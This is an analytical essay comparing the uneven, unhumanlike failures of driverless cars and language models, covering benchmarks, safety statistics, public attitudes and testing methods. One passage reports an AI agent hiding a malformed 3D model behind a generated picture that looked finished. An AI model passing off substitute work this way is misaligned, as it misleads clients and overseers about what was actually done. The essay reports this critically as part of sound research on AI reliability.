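None of the models could do it reliably. They wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but the puzzles were often impossible. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check, which can't happen because Black would have had to get out of check before White moved again. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable, but would have made sure that the puzzles worked. The program had loaded chess software that could have verified the positions. In separate sessions, the researchers pointed out the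 errors to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but it kept using the same failing method.

Anyone who tried to move a piece would notice the novice's mistake immediately, but a client who doesn't play chess might accept the model's page and pay for it. Mineault and colleagues therefore want AI to make fewer errors, and they want people to be able to detect and interpret the errors it does make. The invalid puzzles are unhumanlike errors because an attentive person who could write the rest of the program would rarely leave them in.

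The researchers think this pattern arises because models learn from what people write and do, which contains few traces of the thinking behind it. People seldom write down the moment when they noticed that a plan was failing and tried another. The paper calls the missing abilities "cognitive dark matter", and they include monitoring one's own work, switching strategy and understanding other people. It proposes training models on records of human thinking, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity, with about 500 hours of recordings as a first milestone. Nobody has yet shown that this would work at scale.

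They also offer statistical evidence, based on how success declines as tasks get longer. Suppose a long task consists of many small steps, and each step carries the same risk of an error that ruins the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with length. Let *t*80 be the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes 80 percent of the time, and *t*50 the length it completes half the time. Under a constant risk,

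*t*80 / *t*50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32.

For leading models since GPT-4, the ratio of the task length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time to the length at which they succeed half the time (*t*50) has been about 0.2. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the ratio is 0.04 for people. A model that completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks would therefore complete half of five-hour tasks, while a person with the same success rate at one hour would complete half of 25-hour tasks. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, *t*50 rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models have become much less likely to make a mistake at each step, but have not become as good as people at recovering from mistakes.

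The evidence for the human side of this comparison is weak. The researchers fitted the human curve to two success rates, 50 percent on tasks of about 90 minutes and 20 percent on tasks of 16 hours. The same curve implies that people fail a fifth of tasks that take only about four minutes. A more likely explanation for the two rates is that some of the people lacked the skills for some of the tasks, or gave up. If half of a group can do a job of any length and the other half can't do it at all, the group's success rate stays at 50 percent however long the job is, even if nobody ever recovers from a mistake.

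The chess page is better evidence for the claim about kinds of failure, though it is a single task and the models are now a year old. The authors acknowledged that newer models might get it right.

### Are the weak spots disappearing?

Models have often overcome a weakness soon after someone measured it. In their review, Margondai and colleagues describe a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts scored 65 percent in late 2023 and the best model scored 39 percent. Models outscored the experts within about a year. They find that models have repeatedly taken one to two years to catch up in this way, and that people's remaining advantages have also been shrinking.

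*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares two Google models on two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.0 standard deviations above the human average in a maths contest but 1.0 below it on visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.3 above in maths and 0.5 above on the puzzles, so the gap between the two skills fell from 3.0 to 1.8 standard deviations. The researchers chose these tasks to illustrate a method, and two tasks are too few to show whether the models' abilities became more even overall.

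Anthropic's results for two successive versions of one model cover a wider range of tests, five of which are shown in the table. The last column gives the share of the gap between the old version's score and 100 percent that the new version closed.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 83.5% | 89.3% | 35% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 65.6% | 74.2% | 25% |
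| Reading charts (Chartography) | 44.8% | 73.4% | 52% |
| Controlling simulated robots (RoboDojo Sim) | 27.6% | 64.9% | 52% |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 29% |

The three lowest scores rose by the most points, and the gap between the best and worst results narrowed from 66 points to 48. This supports the view that weaker skills are catching up. But a model that already scores 83.5 percent has little room to improve, so scores will get closer together as they approach 100 percent, whether or not the underlying abilities become more even. The weakest skill made up a slightly smaller share of its shortfall from 100 percent than the strongest did.

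These weaknesses also already had benchmarks, so developers could see the low scores and work on raising them. Nobody had a benchmark for whether the puzzles on a chess page are legal, and progress on measured weaknesses doesn't help a user who meets an unmeasured one. Similarly, Waymo fixed its software for towed pickups within days, but its cars later had trouble with school buses and closed lanes.

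Some people expect the unevenness to stop mattering even if it never disappears. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes the view that AI will have more than enough intelligence in every area, as happened in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the program. A chess program's weakest moves are still better than a grandmaster's best guess in most positions. The same could happen in other fields, but chess has fixed rules and a clear result, unlike freelance design. Morris and colleagues mention the possibility that a sufficiently advanced AI would teach itself whatever it lacked, but they expect the unevenness to last.

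Another reply is that people are uneven too. An excellent surgeon may be bad at arithmetic. Karpathy had taken this view by the end of 2025, and his essay *2025 LLM Year in Review* (reposted in 2026) describes human intelligence as jagged in its own way. Morris and colleagues agree that nobody is equally good at everything, so they call a model jagged only where its strengths and weaknesses depart from the usual human pattern.

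The reply is correct, but it is still hard to decide which tasks to give a model. People learn over a lifetime which human abilities go together. Users can also learn which abilities go together in a particular model, but a new version may change the pattern within months, as the jump in Fable's robotics score shows.

### Cummings's argument from cars to chatbots

Language models, then, do have uneven profiles. Whether the record of driverless cars tells us anything more about them is a separate matter. Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2023 that it does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

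1. Cars and language models work on the same principle. Both use statistics learned from data to guess what comes next, whether that is a word or a movement of the steering wheel.
2. A system that works this way does not understand its situation. It can't allow for things it hasn't observed or judge whether its guess is good enough.
3. No training data covers every possibility, so such systems fail in ways that are hard to predict.
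4. Driverless cars have failed like this when the world did not match their training data.

Cummings concludes that language models will fail in the same way as these cars. In one example, from June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn and stopped in the middle of the intersection, where an oncoming car hit it. The robotaxi had predicted that the other car would turn, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. Another example is "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about this in two Tesla models with driver assistance.

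The claim about a shared principle is truer now than when Cummings made it, since Waymo has merged much of its software into larger learned models and trained one component using Gemini. But a shared principle supports the conclusion only if it caused the failures. Investigators traced much of the harm in the Uber and Cruise crashes to rules that engineers had written, such as Uber's one-second delay before braking, which a language model wouldn't have. The companies have not disclosed the cause of most of the other failures.

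"Guessing the next word" also leaves out much of how developers now train language models. As Karpathy's essay explains, most of the progress in 2025 came from rewarding models for answers that a computer could check. A model trained this way still produces one word at a time, but the training favours words that lead to a correct result, whether or not a person would have written them.

Google's model earned its gold medal on new Olympiad problems. This is evidence against Cummings if a lack of understanding means that models cannot solve unfamiliar problems. The narrower claim that models are bad at judging their own guesses is better supported. The Center for AI Safety found that its agents were too optimistic about their work and rarely criticized it. Adding a second agent as a critic improved the results, so developers can reduce this weakness even if they don't eliminate it.

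Plenty of evidence supports the claim that failures are hard to predict. Cummings observes that a car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, and that a language model may answer differently if someone changes the order of the words in a question. But if nobody can predict how learned systems will fail, nobody can use car failures such as phantom braking to predict which mistakes a language model will make, such as producing impossible chess puzzles.

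Lessons from one company's self-driving cars do not always apply to another's. Cummings wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as people, but the later insurance-industry study by Teoh and colleagues found no such excess for Waymo's cars. A weakness that had looked typical of the technology was therefore not typical of its largest American fleet. These lessons may be even less likely to apply to chatbots, which have much less in common with a Cruise robotaxi than a Waymo does.

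Cummings was right that language models would fail in surprising ways. But the evidence from the consultants, the kiwi word problem and the freelance projects shows this directly, and the evidence from cars adds little to it.

### Differences between a driver and a general-purpose model

A robotaxi does one job, and its operator decides where and when. When Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes, the company could bar them from all freeways. Users may give a general-purpose model a legal question, a spreadsheet and a poem within an hour. Its developer can restrict some uses, as Anthropic does by automatically passing many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. But Anthropic does this to prevent misuse, and a question about viruses is easier to recognise than a task at which the model is weak.

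Waymo's separate layer of safety checks is also hard to copy in full for a general-purpose model. Developers can build something similar when the result is easy to check. For example, ordinary chess software would have caught the impossible puzzles. But no such program exists for judging whether an advertisement will make a client's customers trust the company.

Cars and AI agents also work on different timescales. A car may have half a second to respond to a pedestrian, while an agent with 24 hours can revise its work before anyone relies on it. But an agent that misreads a measurement at the start of an architectural project may carry the error into every later drawing, whereas a car that handles one intersection badly without crashing starts afresh at the next. Driving therefore provides little evidence about compounding errors, and most of that evidence comes from language models.

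Cars and language models may seem to fail in similar ways partly because people are more likely to report bizarre errors than ordinary ones. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 are bizarre. If people report 2 percent of the ordinary errors and 40 percent of the bizarre ones, there will be 19 ordinary reports and 20 bizarre ones. About half of the reported errors will be bizarre, although only 5 percent of all errors were. The same bias could make reports about cars and chatbots look similar even if the systems had little in common. Companies have to report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA whether or not they are strange, which reduces the bias for crashes but not for odd behaviour that doesn't cause one. The Remote Labor Index avoids the bias by fixing the projects in advance and counting every failure.

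Some failures of AI agents may have more to do with what training rewards than with what the agent can do. In one freelance project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5's 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures, but it delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator. The bad 3D model shows a lack of skill, while the substitute picture is a separate problem because it hid that lack of skill from anyone who did not open the 3D file. Nobody has established why the agent did this. If training had rewarded work that looks finished, a more capable agent might make this problem worse by producing more convincing substitutes.

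None of the robotaxi failures in the public record involved concealing an error. When a car stops for a school bus and then drives on, for example, onlookers can see the mistake. Evidence about cars is therefore a poor guide to whether agents will conceal bad work.

### What carries over

Evidence from cars applies better to how people use and check language models than to how the models work inside. Any operator that runs thousands of copies of the same software should expect some errors to repeat, as when two Waymos hit the same pickup. Millions of people may ask the same language model similar questions, so a single weakness can give many of them the same wrong answer.

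Driverless cars and language models both carry the risk that a system and its checker share a blind spot. Waymo's driving software and its "Critic" share a model, and nobody outside the company knows whether this has hidden any errors. For language models there are measurements. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched that of human judges on four earlier agents. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work, while the human judges passed 6.25 percent. If both graded all 240 projects, the AI judge passed 43 and people passed 15, so people rejected at least 28 of the 43. According to the Center, judging the work properly requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them.

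That result also bears on Koopman's proposal that robotaxi companies "reset the odometer" after a major software update. The AI judge was accurate on average for the agents its builders had used to adjust it, but the pass rate it gave a newer agent was nearly three times too high. Whether software drives a car or writes reports, a safety record or grading method that was valid for one version needs fresh evidence before anyone relies on it for the next.

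Neither Waymo's good safety record nor Cruise's bad one carries over to language models. Waymo's record shows that a system with strange weaknesses can still cause far fewer injuries than people do when it performs one task in selected cities, with extra sensors and a layer of safety checks. To make the same claim for an AI agent, a company would have to count the agent's serious errors and compare them with those of people doing the same work. For driving, that comparison required more than 50 million miles of travel and a legal duty to report crashes, but there is not yet an agreed unit, like the mile, for measuring how much work a language model has done.

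## Is a better average reason enough to trust a system?

A regulator deciding whether to trust a system enough to allow its use can reasonably start from the total harm it causes and prevents. A user deciding whether to rely on it for a task needs to know how well it works in that particular case, and a good average may be a poor guide to that. For example, a robotaxi fleet could be safe enough overall to deserve its licence but still be a bad way to get home when the roads are flooding.

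### The lives-saved argument

The best-known argument for accepting imperfect driverless cars comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation. They modelled US road deaths in 500 possible futures, which differed in factors such as how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). The table compares two of these futures.

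| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when first sold | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year when they drive 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every future, and over the near term in most of them.

Very little of this benefit comes from cars that are only 10 percent safer. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If such cars drove 2 percent of all miles, they would prevent about 74 deaths a year (37,000 × 0.02 × 0.1). In the early scenario, the cars are about 90 percent safer by 2035. If they drove 30 percent of miles by then, they would prevent about 10,000 deaths a year, when nobody in the late scenario can buy one yet. So the argument depends on early sales making the cars both common and much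 safer sooner. RAND expects this because developers learn from the miles their cars drive.

Kalra warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right policy probably lay between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle developer, and said this had not influenced the report.

The argument is stronger for Waymo's cars than for RAND's hypothetical ones. Cheap rides could lead people to travel further or give up safer buses and trains, as Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* If cars are 10 percent safer per mile, as in RAND's scenario, an 11 percent increase in driving cancels the benefit. With Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, driving would have to increase more than fivefold to cancel it.

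### Who bears the risk?

Koopman agrees that a fleet should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but considers this only a minimum requirement. Suppose driverless cars replaced every human driver and cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims were children in school crosswalks, hit by speeding robotaxis that had run red lights. Koopman expects the public would reject such cars, and thinks the public would be right to reject them.

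The children in this example did not choose the risk, but pedestrians don't choose the risk from human drivers either. The objection is strongest when the new system makes some of these people worse off. Waymo's crash record suggests that pedestrians as a whole are better off with its cars, but a small group, such as road workers, could still face a higher risk that the overall record doesn't show.

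Suppose a machine has a fifth of a human driver's risk of injuring someone in 99.9 percent of situations and ten times the human risk in the other 0.1 percent. For simplicity, suppose also that human drivers are equally likely to injure someone in every situation. The table shows how many people the machine would injure over a distance in which human drivers injure 1,000.

| Situations | Injuries with human drivers | Injuries with the machine |
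|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (99.9%) | 999 | 200 |
| Rare (0.1%) | 1 | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **210** |

The overall risk falls by 79 percent, although people in the rare situations are ten times worse off. If the rare situations make up a share *s* of the total, the machine loses its advantage when

10*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 1, which gives *s* ≈ 0.08, or about 8 percent.

We can do the same calculation for one person, with *s* as the share of that person's present traffic risk that comes from the rare situations. If a child faces 1 percent of this risk beside a stopped school bus, the child's total risk falls by about 70 percent even when that part rises tenfold. But if a road worker faces half of it inside closed lanes, the same tenfold rise brings the worker's total risk to about five times its present level. The objection is therefore more serious for people who spend a lot of time in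 situations the machine handles badly.

The average also gives a company little reason to fix the problem. If the machine handled the rare situations as well as the ordinary ones, total injuries would fall only from 210 to 200.

A regulator could instead allow the machine but restrict where it drives, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. Whether a restriction reduces total harm depends on how narrow it is. If we count the human risk in one situation as 1, giving a rare situation back to human drivers removes 9 units of risk, and giving back an ordinary one adds 0.8. The restriction must therefore cover fewer than about 11 ordinary situations for each rare one. Keeping the machine away from stopped school buses would reduce total harm. Keeping it off the road during school hours probably would not, so anyone who supports that needs another reason.

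Koopman argues that safety should not be judged by a single total. He proposes a list of minimum requirements, all of which a fleet has to meet, an idea borrowed from Herbert Simon, who studied how people make decisions. The requirements include being no worse than human drivers overall, not substantially increasing the risk for any identifiable group of road users, and obeying the rules of the road unless there is a good reason not to. On this view, a company can't make up for passing school buses by having fewer crashes elsewhere.

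Strict requirements can also lead to deaths. If the victims in the rare situations were road workers, the machine in the table would fail the requirement, and banning it would mean 790 more injuries for every 1,000 that human drivers cause. Koopman accepts that a fleet might save somewhat fewer lives at first. The rule also needs a limit on how narrowly groups are defined. If a group can be as narrow as people standing near a pickup that is being towed backwards, almost any new technology will make some group worse off.

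### Are avoidable errors worse?

Koopman would also judge each crash by whether the car could reasonably have avoided it, regardless of who was to blame. An avoidable error is worth taking more seriously than its share of the injuries would suggest. A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane, for example, may misjudge other things as well, and the company could probably have prevented the harm.

But looking only at individual errors leaves out the crashes that the cars prevent, which nobody sees. A reader commenting on Koopman's article about the school buses objected that most human drivers break traffic rules at least ten times a day. The reader wanted Waymo to fix the problem, but preferred whichever approach saves more lives overall.

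People seem to judge harm more severely when it comes from something that was supposed to protect them. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes earlier research on this reaction, called betrayal aversion. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2 percent chance of not working to one with a 1 percent chance of not working and a 0.01 percent chance of causing harm itself. If the two kinds of failure are equally bad, these people accepted almost twice the risk to avoid being harmed by the vaccine. The same reaction to driverless cars could lead people to choose human drivers even when they are more dangerous.

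### How safe do people want the cars to be?

Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019). They asked one group about human drivers and another about driverless cars. Each person saw a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and rated how acceptable each was. The researchers compared the rates that equal shares of the two groups would accept and found that people wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers.

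In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey in South Korea and found a ratio of 5.5 for deaths. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Further experiments suggested that people accepted less risk from driverless cars because they trusted the cars less, not because they feared them more.

We shouldn't take the stated limits too literally. Half of the Koreans surveyed said they would accept about 10 deaths a year per million people from human drivers, but the actual figure was 85, and people still used the roads.

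Waymo's cars have less than a fifth of the human rate of injury crashes, so they already seem to meet the level of safety from injury that people in both countries demanded. The machine in the table would meet it too, because it is 4.8 times as safe overall. But survey respondents were not told that a car might be ten times worse than a human driver in rare situations, so their answers don't show whether they would accept that.

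Americans also want driverless cars to be much safer than the average driver. In the first of three studies by Shariff and colleagues, only 11 percent of respondents would ride in one that was 10 percent safer, the level at which RAND's early scenario starts. This may be partly because people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought 66 percent of accidents would be prevented if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves more highly wanted a safer car.

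In another of the studies, the researchers tried to correct this overconfidence by telling some participants that most people consider themselves better than average. These participants placed themselves at about the 61st percentile of drivers, compared with the 73rd for those who weren't told. They also asked for less safety from a human driver, but they didn't clearly ask for less from a driverless car.

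Newer British research suggests that many people judge safety by how a driver behaves rather than by crash rates. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, driverless cars in Great Britain have to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on workshops about this standard with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Most of them thought the average driver was too low a standard. When they described good driving, they talked about anticipating hazards and considering other road users, and rarely mentioned casualty figures. City drivers agreed that arriving without incident was not enough if the driver had broken rules on the way. By that standard, a robotaxi that illegally passes a school bus has driven badly even if it hits nobody. The sample was small and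 not representative, but these views are close to Koopman's.

DG Cities, a firm that helped to run the workshops, did ask about relative safety in a survey. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 37 percent of people would use a driverless car that was as safe as a careful and competent driver. The share rose to 57 percent if the car was slightly safer and about 75 percent if it was much safer, but fell to under 4 percent if it was slightly less safe.

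Driverless cars' good safety record doesn't seem to have won Americans' trust yet. In *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over those years, and that malfunction was their most common concern about automation. Public opinion affects how many lives the cars save, because they can't prevent crashes if people refuse to use them, but it can't settle whether it is right to allow them.

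### How people generalise from a few successes

The average is a fairly good guide for a robotaxi passenger, because one ride includes hundreds of ordinary situations and the passenger can't hand the difficult ones to somebody else. But someone with a legal question has to decide whether to rely on a language model for that one task.

Nobody can test a model on everything, so people guess from what they have already seen it do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how they guess. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks that included mathematics, law and moral reasoning.

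For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The changes they did make were regular enough that a small language model could predict fairly well which pairs would cause them. It predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates more often than a right one.

Guessing from one answer how a model will do on another question can go badly wrong when its abilities are uneven. For example, Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly calculated an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It also correctly answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two simple stories described something clearly wrong. In both cases, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right, a guess that would usually be correct about a person.

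A model can match or beat another on every question and still serve people worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. After a short trial, people use the first only for arithmetic but trust the second with all three subjects. If they have 100 questions of each kind, the first model gives them 100 right answers, and the second gives them 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, people are better off with the weaker model.

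The researchers then tested eight real models for this effect, scoring how well people's likely expectations matched each model's answers. GPT-4, the most capable model, scored best for users who would rely on a model if they thought it more likely to be right than wrong, but worst for users who needed to be 99 percent sure. A capable model gets more of the first questions right, which makes people more confident in its answers to later questions, including the ones it will get wrong.

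The result for cautious users is weaker than it sounds. The eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, so people were about equally bad at anticipating the errors of every model. The researchers also used the small model's predictions of what people would believe, instead of asking people about each of the eight. The models are now old, and people may have since learned more about where such systems fail.

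### What hidden weaknesses cost a user

If people could see where a system was weak, they could use it for other tasks and lose little. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) works out mathematically how much they lose by not knowing.

The model places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system knows the right answers at certain points and has to estimate the answers between them. The right answer varies randomly along the line, so the estimates get worse further from the known points. At a distance *d* into a gap of length *L*, the expected squared error is

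*d*(*L* − *d*) / *L*

This is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, and it averages *L*/6 over the whole gap.

Gans compares the line to a bridge, with the known points as its pylons. Suppose the spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80 percent of the distance on the long spans. The average span under the walker's feet is therefore

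0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

A test that gives every span of a bridge equal weight makes the bridge look safer than it is for a person walking across it, an effect statisticians call the inspection paradox.

Gans turns this into a decision by giving each use of the system a value of 1 − error/*q*, where *q* is the largest error at which the system is still worth using. Not using it has a value of 0. The table applies this formula to the bridge with *q* = 1.

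| Way of using or judging the system | Average error | Value per task |
|---|---|---|
| Judging it by a test that weights all spans equally | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Actually using it for every task | 1.13 | −0.13 |
| Using it only on short spans, a fifth of tasks | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Someone who believes the test result will use the system for everything and end up worse off. Someone who knows the true average but not where the system is weak won't use it and will gain nothing. Someone who also knows where it is weak can benefit by using it only where it is reliable.

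In the full version of the model, the known points are randomly spaced. Gans's formulas imply that if a user who can't see the weaknesses would just break even, a user who always knew the local error would gain about a third of the value of a perfect system.

Whether an average is good enough depends on how much harm an error does. If *q* were 2 instead of 1, the error would be tolerable even in the middle of a long span, and knowing where the system is weak would not help. The same system could be worth using unchecked for the first draft of an email, but not for a court filing.

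Making the system better overall doesn't necessarily make it more even. If developers double the number of pylons everywhere, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres and the errors halve, but the walker still spends 80 percent of the distance on the longer spans. Working on the worst gaps helps more. Adding one pylon in the middle of the 8-metre span reduces the average span under the walker from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while adding one in the middle of the 2-metre span reduces it only to 6.6. A test that weights spans equally would give both changes the same score, so a developer who wants a better score has no reason to choose the more useful one.

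Gans's model is theoretical and uses no data on real systems. It also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. In practice, developers may have the most training data for the most common tasks, in which case users would run into the gaps less often than the model implies. This is probably true of robotaxis, which spend most of their time in ordinary traffic and have a lot of data on it. It is less likely for someone who uses a language model for specialised work.

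Users can look for the weak areas by checking the system's answers, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. If tasks differ in ten features, each with two possibilities, there are 1,024 kinds of task, and testing ten answers of each kind would take more than 10,000 checks. People who have learned to avoid a weak area may also never find out that a later version has fixed it.

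## How should a system with unfamiliar failures be tested?

The most direct way to test a driverless car is to drive it and count what goes wrong, but this is very slow when failures are rare. Suppose a car has the same chance *p* of failing in every mile. Its chance of driving *N* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If it does so, testers can rule out any *p* that would have made such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The borderline is

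(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*.

According to the statistical rule of three, a system that has driven a million miles without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to US roads, where 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. They calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table gives the miles needed for this and two harder goals.

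| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, if there are no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like the human one to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the cars are better than people, if their true rate is 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

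Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers could easily miss the first goal. It would average 0.6 deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have a 45 percent chance of at least one. If there were two deaths, the 3 in the rule of three would become 6.3, and the fleet would need about 580 million miles in total. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot "simply drive their way to safety".

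The calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. Suppose a new car has either a tenth of the human death rate or twice the human rate, and it then drives 100 million miles without a death. Someone who was 90 percent sure beforehand that it was the safer kind should now be 99 percent sure, while someone who was 50 percent sure should now be only 89 percent sure. The post accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence after the driving depends heavily on confidence before it.

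### Counting encounters instead of miles

A low failure rate per mile is weak evidence about how driverless cars handle any one situation. An upper limit on the failure rate in that situation has to be based on how many times the cars have encountered it. If they have encountered 1,000 stopped school buses without a violation, the true rate could still be 3 in 1,000, however many miles they drove in between. At that rate, a fleet that encountered 5,000 stopped buses a week would illegally pass about 15 of them.

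The table applies the rule to 271 million miles, the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. The situations are invented, and the cars are assumed to have handled every encounter correctly.

| How often the situation arises | Encounters | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 miles | 271,000 | 1 in 90,000 |
| Every million miles | 271 | 1 in 90 |
| Every 10 million miles | 27 | 1 in 9 |

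The encounters also need to vary. Stopping behind the same bus at the same stop on a thousand mornings is closer to one test than to a thousand, and it is poor evidence of how the car will handle a bus that it approaches from a side street.

Counting encounters is harder than counting miles, because a company may rely on its cars to detect them. Suppose the cars meet 1,000 closed lanes, recognise 990 of them and drive into the other 10. Their records could show 990 encounters and no failures. To find the missing 10, someone would have to compare the records with an independent source, such as a highway department's list of closures.

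### Scenario tests and simulation

In a scenario test, engineers set up a situation on a track or in a simulator and see what the car does. A simulator can repeat a rare event thousands of times, so engineers don't have to wait for it to happen on the road. But a million runs without a failure limit the failure rate only inside the simulator. A real traffic cone may be dirty, bent or half hidden in ways that the simulated ones are not. If the simulator and the driving software share a model, as Waymo's do, the simulator may leave out the same things that the software fails to recognize.

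Scenario tests also miss situations that nobody thought to include. Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver, for example, leaves out dangers that the car creates by itself.

Engineers can find some unexpected failures by taking a familiar scene and varying it. They don't have to work out the ideal path for each version, because they know certain changes shouldn't affect what the car does. A car should stay stopped for a school bus whether the bus is clean or muddy, and whether or not another car is waiting behind. Alcorn and colleagues did something similar when they rotated ordinary objects until image networks misnamed them.

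A scene with ten features and four options for each has 4^10, or about a million, possible versions. But most failures might depend on only one or two features, and a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair of options. Testing pairs could still miss a fault like the one behind Waymo's utility-pole crash, which required four conditions at once. Covering every set of four options would take at least 256 scenes, and probably many more.

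This kind of search finds failures but doesn't measure how often they happen on the road. If a car fails in 40 of 1,000 altered scenes, its failure rate in traffic could be far below 4 percent, because the engineers chose strange scenes on purpose. The search also can't find a failure that depends on a feature nobody varied.

### Safety cases

No single test covers everything, so regulators increasingly ask for a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. For example, to support the claim that a car will stay stopped for a school bus, the company might have to give evidence that the car detects the bus, that it reads the signals correctly, and that no other part of the software can override the decision to wait.

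On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must use a safety case and monitoring after release to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-road testing as requirements. The rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a GlobalAutoRegs record of a March meeting. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), Stefano Ammirati of the international motoring federation called the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

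A safety case can reveal an assumption that a driving test would miss. For example, Waymo's rule about clearing the way for priority vehicles caused trouble at school buses only after an update changed the software's predictions. A good safety case would have recorded that the rule was safe only under the old predictions, so that someone would recheck it before the update. But Waymo already uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and treats its crash statistics as "retrospective validation", and the school-bus fault still reached the road.

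The value of a safety case depends heavily on who checks it. Steven Shladover, a transport engineer, proposed in Scientific American that regulators should review and approve a safety case before a company deploys its cars. He said it should list the "reasonably foreseeable hazards" and give quantitative evidence that the company has reduced each one. Independent reviewers may notice a hazard that the company overlooked, but they are less likely to notice one that nobody would expect, which is the main difficulty with unhumanlike errors.

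### Staged release and incident reports

Real traffic contains situations that no tester has imagined, so some failures will appear only after release. A company can limit the harm by first installing new software on a small part of its fleet. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week, and an update makes the cars pass 1 percent of them illegally. If 2 percent of the cars get the update, they will meet about 300 buses in three weeks and have a 95 percent chance of revealing the fault. They will commit about three violations in that time, compared with about 150 if the whole fleet had the update.

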